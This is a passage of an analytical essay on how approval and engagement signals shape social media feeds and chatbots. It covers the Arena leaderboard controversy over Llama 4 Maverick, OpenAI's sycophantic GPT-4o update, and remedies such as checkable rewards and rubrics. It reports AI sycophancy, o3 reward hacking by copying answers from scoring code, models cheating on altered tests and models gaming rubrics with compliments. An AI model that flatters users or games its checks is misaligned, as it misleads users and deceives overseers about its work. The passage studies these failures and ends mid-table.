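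Political parties told Facebook much the same. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

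These accounts have weaknesses. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. Nobody had a comparison group of parties unaffected by the change. In Spain, a security firm counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on public pages about politics, but the 15 months it covered began with clashes over Catalan independence. Still, these were people in several countries describing their own decisions, and Facebook's data scientists took them seriously. A team of them wrote that "our approach has had unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

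By its own measures, Facebook got much of what it wanted. The fall in comments slowed, and in most tests more people used Facebook each day. People also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In response to the reporting, Facebook's spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint about what publishers and parties had started to write.

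This comes closer to a complete competition loop than anything on record for AI. A ranking rewarded a habit, and rival authors took it up and said they did so because of the ranking. The evidence lacks a measure of how much the supply of posts changed and how much of that change the ranking then rewarded.

### Authors who choose between clickbait and quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a formal model of authors competing for a reader's attention under a ranking that rewards clickbait. In equilibrium, where no author can do better by changing strategy, the posts with the most clickbait also tend to have the highest quality.

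Each author in the model chooses an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of clickbait, *c*. In the version for a site like Twitter, three simple formulas describe the consequences:

$$\text{engagement} = q + c \qquad \text{value to reader} = \alpha + q - \frac{c}{t} \qquad \text{cost to author} = q + \gamma c$$

Quality and clickbait raise engagement equally, but clickbait takes less effort to produce, because *γ* is less than 1. Clickbait also annoys the reader, whose tolerance for it is *t*. The constant *α* is the value of a post that took no effort. The site shows the reader the post with the highest engagement, excluding any with a value below zero, because the reader would abandon those. Being shown is worth 1 to an author.

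The posts below are invented examples, with *α* and *t* set at 1 and *γ* at 0.1:

| Post | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Value to reader | Cost to author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful and plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pure clickbait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Careful with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 |

Pure clickbait outranks the careful, plain post and takes a fifth of the effort to make. Adding more clickbait would make the reader leave, so an author who wants to outrank it has to add quality, which makes the reader willing to tolerate still more clickbait. The winning post is as well researched as the plain one, but the clickbait added to raise engagement cancels out the benefit to the reader, who is no better off than if she had closed the app.

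If the site had picked posts at random, authors would have had no reason to make any effort, and the reader would have received a value of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all readers are alike and effortless posts have some value, engagement ranking always leaves readers worse off than random selection. With two types of reader, engagement ranking can leave them better or worse off. When readers' tolerance for clickbait varies widely, a site can get less engagement by ranking for engagement than by ranking for quality, because authors target narrow groups and have little reason to improve quality.

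Immorlica and colleagues also find, counterintuitively, that the average quality of what people read falls when clickbait becomes harder to produce, because authors still need clickbait to win and have less effort left for quality. They conclude that publishing the ranking formula could help, since authors would waste less effort working out how to game it.

They tested the link between clickbait and quality on tweets from Milli and colleagues' study, using anger as a proxy for clickbait and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlations were weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test is poor evidence about quality, and less persuasive than the model's logic, because likes measure popularity and the anger itself may have attracted them.

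People also adapt by choosing which opinions to post. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024) models people who have fixed opinions but may post different ones to get likes. On a divisive topic, people with neutral views can gain likes by taking a side. If they all do so, neutral posts vanish and their feeds fill with opinions they dislike, which leaves them worse off than if they had all been honest. In this model, personalised ranking weakens the trap by showing people posts they agree with, so a neutral post can reach the readers who will like it.

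### Whether accuracy suffers

In the best-known study on accuracy, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 true and false stories on Twitter and found that the false ones spread farther and faster. This was still true when they removed automated accounts, so people were mainly responsible. The stories dated from 2006 to 2017, and Twitter did not introduce its ranked feed until 2016, so for most of that time false stories spread without help from engagement ranking.

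Outrage may be part of the reason. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) used more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets to compare unreliable sources with trustworthy ones. Across three sets of tweets, the odds that replies contained outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high for unreliable sources. The lowest figure came from the fairest comparison, in which the same users had posted both kinds of link. On both Facebook and Twitter, links that provoked outrage were shared more, whether or not the source was reliable.

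The researchers also ran two experiments with headlines that fact-checkers had judged true or false. In the first, 730 people said how likely they would be to share each headline. They were more willing to share the ones that provoked outrage, and about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. In the second, 745 other people rated how accurate the headlines were. On average they could tell true from false, and outrage made no significant difference to how well they did so. It seems that many people can recognise a false headline when asked, but accuracy has little influence on what they share. On Facebook, links that provoked anger also got more shares from people who hadn't opened them, although other emotional reactions had a similar effect.

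These studies examine how people share things with one another, so they can't establish how much ranking adds. Most of the evidence also concerns the reliability of whole sources, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Ranking could well make matters worse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024) notes that an algorithm may promote a false article because people are furious that it is false. But Brady, who worked on this study and the earlier one on likes, said in Northwestern University's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024) that "both algorithms and human psychology are to blame". The researchers still hoped to isolate the algorithms' share.

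Facebook itself ran the nearest thing to such a test. Its 2018 formula gave a post extra credit if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. According to Hagey and Horwitz, reducing this credit for posts about health and civic affairs reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. The quoted documents don't include the size of the effect. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, declined to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce the interactions Facebook was trying to increase.

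A ranking can also reduce how much bad information people see. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to give some users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the ranked feed. This may be partly because Facebook had reduced the credit for reshared posts on civic and health topics a few months earlier. A ranking's effect on accuracy depends on everything the company has put into it, not only engagement.

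### Changing people's feeds

The 2020 experiments are also the main evidence against the idea that ranking makes people more politically hostile. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the sites, but it had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. If engagement ranking had been steadily increasing polarisation, one might expect some improvement when it stopped.

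That improvement might not appear for at least two reasons. Milli and colleagues point out that publishers and politicians went on writing for everyone else's ranked feeds, so participants who switched to a chronological feed still read posts that the ranking had shaped. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that ranking may also have effects that last after someone switches it off.

To test this, they paid X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one shifted political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among people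 who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no such effect.

The difference probably has to do with whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had never switched. In terms of the simple loop model, the ranking had caused a disturbance that would continue after the ranking was turned off. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. X's ranking might also reflect its owner's preferences, not just what users find engaging.

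Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did change it, by altering only people's exposure to the most hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while the rest kept their normal feeds.

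People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the trend in American politics. The sizes are uncertain, because the margins of error around both estimates nearly reach zero. Oddly, increasing exposure by 23% had as large an effect as cutting it by 91%. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were the cause.

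These results are consistent with each other. Hostile posts can make people feel colder towards opponents even if switching from one whole feed to another has no measurable effect, since the switch may change too many things at once or change the amount of hostility too little. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they liked and reposted. A larger study might detect a small drop, but it seems that X could show people far less hostility without losing much engagement.

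### A platform with simulated users

If ranking were the main cause of these problems, a platform without it should have few of them. No company has let researchers rebuild its social network, so Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated one. They created 500 users with backgrounds taken from a survey of American voters and used GPT-4o mini to choose what each user posted, what they reposted and whom they followed.

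The users soon sorted themselves by party. A tenth of them collected 75% to 80% of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90% of reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, although the correlation was only 0.11. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement.

The basic set-up doesn't fully support that conclusion, because half of each user's feed consisted of strangers' posts that the software had picked based on reposts. A version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed people from their own party almost as exclusively as before, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Ranking by reposts therefore seems to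 have concentrated attention on a few users, while the political sorting seems to have come from users' own choices.

It is unclear how closely simulated users behave like people, and language models may exaggerate partisan stereotypes. Another simulation study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a researcher at Meta, used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of getting people to engage with verified news. In a limited check, its results for adding more news broadly agreed with those of a similar study of real people. Moving news to the top of the feed worked better than adding more of it or having celebrities endorse it, so position alone can matter a good deal.

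### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Among chatbots, those trained on thumbs-up ratings are the most like social media feeds. Giving a thumbs-up takes as little thought as liking a post, and chatbot companies, like social media companies, compete for users' time and return visits. In both settings, a habit that earns quick approval can spread without anyone deciding that it is a good idea.

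Training can also change a model faster than a ranking changes how people write. A feed can promote only what somebody has already written, and the Polish party's shift to 80% negative posts took up to 15 months. RLHF selects responses and adapts the model to those choices in the same process. In El and Zou's experiment with simulated audiences, training on the audience's choices nearly tripled the disinformation in one model's social media posts.

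But much AI training relies on more deliberate judgements than a like. An Arena vote or a paid rater's choice is closer to an answer to Milli and colleagues' question about which tweets people wanted to see. The feed they built from those answers contained less anger than Twitter's, but also fewer posts from the other political side. If the same is true of chatbots, training on considered votes should produce less outrage than social media does, but still plenty of agreement with the user. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's preference data leaned towards agreement.

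Outrage is also less useful in a private conversation. People share an infuriating headline partly to show others where they stand, which may be why its accuracy matters so little to them. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a clause in her lease has no audience to impress and wants to know what the clause means.

Arena's blind comparisons also remove the influence of popularity, since voters can't see which model is popular. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, however, hiding follower and repost counts barely changed the network, probably because the software still promoted popular posts. Arena's protection is stronger, at least until it publishes the ranking, because its scoring also doesn't reward a model for appearing more often.

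Developers can train paid raters, test them on questions with known answers and pay them more for accurate verdicts, a kind of control that a social media feed lacks. But raters still read quickly, and the crowd-workers in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study missed more errors when the writing was assertive.

The comparison with social media is weakest where a computer can check the answer. A developer can reward a model for writing code that passes its tests, whatever anyone thinks of the code's style. Very little in a social media feed can be checked that way, and the same is true of much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether they were right to be angry with a friend. The record of social media is a more useful warning for those requests.

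Chatbot users also have more to lose from a mistake. Sharing a false headline usually does the sharer no harm, but someone who misreads her lease because of a chatbot could lose her deposit. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, authors have to add quality along with the clickbait because readers will otherwise leave. The model assumes, however, that readers can judge the value of what they read. The tenant may have given the chatbot's answer a thumbs up months before the landlord keeps her deposit, and she may never connect the two. Users have no reason to leave over a fault they can't see, so a company can make its chatbot more persuasive without making it more accurate.

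## Two AI releases that followed the votes

In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each released a chatbot tuned to suit what people liked, and each faced complaints within days. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned to human preference, on Arena, where it came second. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users to help train a new version of GPT-4o, and the users who tried it before its release preferred it.

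### Llama 4 Maverick

Maverick is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 points on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That qualifier was easy to overlook. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison reported that Maverick ranked second, and later added a correction because the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download.

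On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its answers in the battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

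The drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. The released model was also fairly good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index of general capability, out of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time.

Length and formatting explain little of the gap. When Arena adjusted for them, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, so most of its advantage over the released version came from something else. Tone and emojis may account for part of it, since the model also fell when Arena adjusted for those. The experimental version may also have given better answers. Arena didn't explain in its statement how Meta had tuned the model, and the published battles record which answers people chose, not which were correct. The case shows that a company could advertise the rank of a model its customers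 would not get, but it doesn't show that voters preferred wrong answers.

Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. It blamed their uneven quality on services that were still setting them up. In January 2026 its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

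### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had tested many other versions on Arena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering 2 million battles and counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, all under codenames. They found another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic labs had none.

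Arena did not publish the scores of model versions that a developer decided not to release. A developer could test many versions and release only the highest scorer, without the public knowing about the rest. Arena replied that it published only the score of the model a company released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) objected that this reply didn't address the cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model disclosing how many variants the company had tested and their scores.

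Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They began the study because they suspected Arena was showing their model to visitors too rarely. They also accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

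### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters several copies of the same model, each of which should win half of its battles. After *n* votes, a copy's recorded win rate will typically be off by 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, one extra win in 100 is worth about 7 Arena points, so the typical error in the score is about 347/√*n*. If the developer publishes only the highest of *N* scores, that score will on average be too high by

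$$e_N \times \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The number *e*_N is how far the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The table gives the undeserved gain in Arena points:

| Votes for each copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
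| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table, which ignores ties. This gain comes from luck, and it shrinks as people vote after the release. When these new votes make up half of the votes behind a score, about half of the gain remains.

Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates of its size. The estimate in a summary is roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the one in the main text is about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that these figures depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary.

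The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. With margins of around 20 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But where scores are this close, chance can still move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

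Real variants usually differ in popularity. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants vary by a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will be about 33 points above the average variant's, with about 28 points from real popularity and 5 from luck. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same distinction and defends the gain from real popularity, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

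That defence works if the most popular variant also gives the best answers. But a variant could gain its 28 points through emoticons and a cheerful tone, and new votes would not remove that advantage. A company that picks a release this way is doing best-of-N sampling on whole models.

### Unequal access to data

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a start-up.

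LMArena countered that open models had received 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it said the paper reported. The two numbers differ mostly because the paper's low figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

The biggest labs got more battles partly because Arena showed the top-ranked models more often, to make the site more enjoyable. Under the policy LMArena published in May 2025, a top-ten model was about three times as likely to appear as an ordinary one. Extra battles don't in themselves raise a model's score, but they give its company more prompts. A high rank could therefore help a company train a successor that ranks even higher.

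The prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how useful such data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training examples. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

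| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted gain of 112% is the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena reasonably objected that the test used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, with no human votes, so it did not establish a gain on the live leaderboard. Feuer and colleagues had found that an AI judge on a version of this test penalized a sarcastic tone far more than a factual error, so style may account for many of the extra wins.

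Cohere's summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a cycle in which familiarity with past data raises scores in the next round. The experiment covers one round of that cycle, with a language model in place of the voters. The MMLU scores barely changed, which suggests the models got better at Arena's questions without gaining or losing much general knowledge.

A model that does well on Arena's questions can also have weaknesses that go unnoticed. Arena prompts could not exceed 12,000 characters, or a few pages of text, according to Singh and colleagues, so votes could not show how well models handled much longer texts. On a test of understanding long stories by the website Fiction.live, Maverick got 28.1% of answers right at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

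### Arena's new rules

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label would stay until people had cast 2,000 votes after the model's release. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard and a list of the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's software listed only 47 as retired.

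The rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score published before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena now labels any score based on anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the developer tried.

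These rules should prevent another substitution like Maverick's and limit the benefit of lucky scores. But a later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants in private. It omits the three-variant limit that Singh and colleagues recommended and their proposal to publish every score. A company can still pick the variant whose style voters like best, as long as it releases that variant. The new rule could even spread such a style, because the public would get the vote-winning model instead of a plainer one.

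### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

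OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

A signal can lose influence in this way without becoming less accurate. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 points higher than a reply that agrees with the user's false belief, and the thumbs reward scores the correction 0.5 points lower. The correction leads by 0.4 points if the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, but by only 0.1 if it makes up 40%. If the base model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and the pressure is 4, the formula that Shapira and colleagues used gives agreement in 8%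 of answers with the first mixture and 22% with the second, even though both mixtures still favour the correction.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change might have contributed. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is therefore good evidence that a model can become more sycophantic when its developer gives users' ratings more weight, but it can't show how much of the change those ratings caused.

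### Good results and overruled doubts

The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests before the release. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives different versions to separate groups of users and compares the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 40 interviews, that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

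Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

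The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had already identified the problem and still based its decision on the popularity figures.

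It is less clear why people complained about a model that test users had liked. One possible reason is that users may be pleased by a single compliment but learn that the compliments mean little when they see the model praise a stranger's terrible idea. The complaints may also have come from a minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the update.

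Return visits are also an ambiguous sign of quality. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people, researchers from OpenAI and MIT found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company that counted only return visits would have recorded these users as successes.

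### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

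The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The complaints had led OpenAI to remove the most extreme version within days, but milder sycophancy remained for months.

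Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and individual cases can't establish how much the training contributed. But the cases do suggest that an agreeable chatbot can do much more serious harm than inflating someone's opinion of a business idea.

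### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. To train it, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, a more direct approach than hoping that other signals would keep flattery down. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results for the latest GPT-4o and two GPT-5 models on prompts chosen to bring out sycophancy:

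| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI designed both the training and the tests, so both may have missed the same forms of flattery. The fast version also gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o did, according to an AI fact-checker that OpenAI had compared with human fact-checkers.

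OpenAI later extended this work to users in distress. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%. More than 170 mental health experts had helped with the update.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people were unhappy with GPT-5, the more accurate and less flattering model. They found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, adding remarks such as "Good question". In a post quoted in the forum discussion *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The user who quoted the post complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before.

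Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, but the April update had also increased return visits.

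When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that feedback from the model's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. One model's popularity had thus influenced its successors, this time through product decisions that OpenAI described openly. That is one step of a feedback loop, but it isn't evidence that sycophancy grew. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026.

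OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because the model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month and selected it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% of OpenAI's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, adds that officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm had been difficult to contain.

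More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026). Others tried to build their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI retired the model against the wishes of its most devoted users, so the company does not always follow popularity, even under commercial pressure.

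### What complaints can correct

In both cases, public backlash restrained the feedback loop. Arena exposed the Maverick substitution within days of the launch, and OpenAI began withdrawing its update within three days of completing the release. Such a backlash can weaken a feedback loop before anyone trains another model on the results.

The check worked in both cases because people could see what was wrong. Testers could download Maverick and compare it with the version on Arena, which would have been much harder if Meta had kept the model's files private. Users could recognise GPT-4o's flattery and post examples of it.

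Complaints are also a popularity signal, and they don't always favour accuracy. They pushed OpenAI away from flattery in April 2025, but in August they led it to bring back a more flattering model. In both cases, the company heard most from the people who felt most strongly.

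## Ways to weaken the loop and how well they work

Complaints can't correct faults that people don't notice. Those faults need another remedy, such as a different measure, better-informed raters or a different way of counting votes.

A remedy can change the score the public sees, what a developer gains by pleasing voters, or both. Arena's style control, for example, reduces the credit for long answers in the published ranking, so a lab that wants a high rank has less reason to train for length. But the votes still favour long answers, so a lab that trains a reward model on the raw votes reproduces the full bias. Factuality weighting has less influence because visitors have to switch it on. The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs would act on training directly, and so would debate if developers used it to train models.

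### Rewards that a computer can check

If a developer rewards a program only for passing its tests, headings and compliments don't increase the reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models trained for correctness misled people far less often than models trained for approval.

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass any test on recent dates. A test on 1900 would catch the error. A formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, covers all years, but someone still has to specify what the program should do. If that specification defines a leap year as one divisible by four, the computer will correctly accept a proof that the faulty program meets it.

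Models can also learn to pass a test without doing the task. The computer scientist Kang wrote in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that AI agents are "incredibly good at reward hacking benchmarks". In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on another. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR suspected that cheating was more common on the first set because o3 could read the scoring code.

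In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass was a sign of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating, but it also made models worse at the original tasks, where they had used the tests to find their mistakes.

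Another option is to have an agent test the finished product by using it. To train the model that gained 50 points, Arena had an agent click through the applications the model built. Arena also reports that, with extra computation spent on each request, the agent's checks raised results from 55.4% to 75.5%. An agent can find a button that does nothing, but it is a poor judge of whether anybody would want the application.

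### Rubrics for answers without an answer key

For an explanation of a lease, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the lease might give 4 points for the correct notice period, 4 for the conditions for returning the deposit and 2 for plain language. An answer that is charming but wrong about both facts would score 0.2, though it might have won a preference vote.

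In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, and these did better on a medical test than models trained on an AI judge's overall rating. The test also used rubrics, written by doctors, so it probably favoured models trained to meet criteria. It is less clear that the answers would have been better for patients.

Models game rubrics too. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that models in training began to open with compliments to the user and to praise their own answers. The researchers had to write another rubric to penalise this.

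A rubric works best when each criterion requires a fact that the judge can verify. For example, "States the correct notice period" is hard to satisfy with style if the judge has the lease, whereas a judge applying "Shows a thorough understanding" makes much the same decision as a voter.

### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

A developer can also keep human approval as the reward but ask people for it later, after they have seen what happened. When people rate an answer right away, they rate what they expect to happen, and the answer may have created that expectation.

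Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a printer will work with her old laptop. The listing doesn't say, and there is a 40% chance that it will work. She rates the conversation +1 if she thinks she has a working printer, −1 if she has bought a useless one and 0 if she buys nothing.

| Chatbot's reply | What she does | Rating straight away | Average rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
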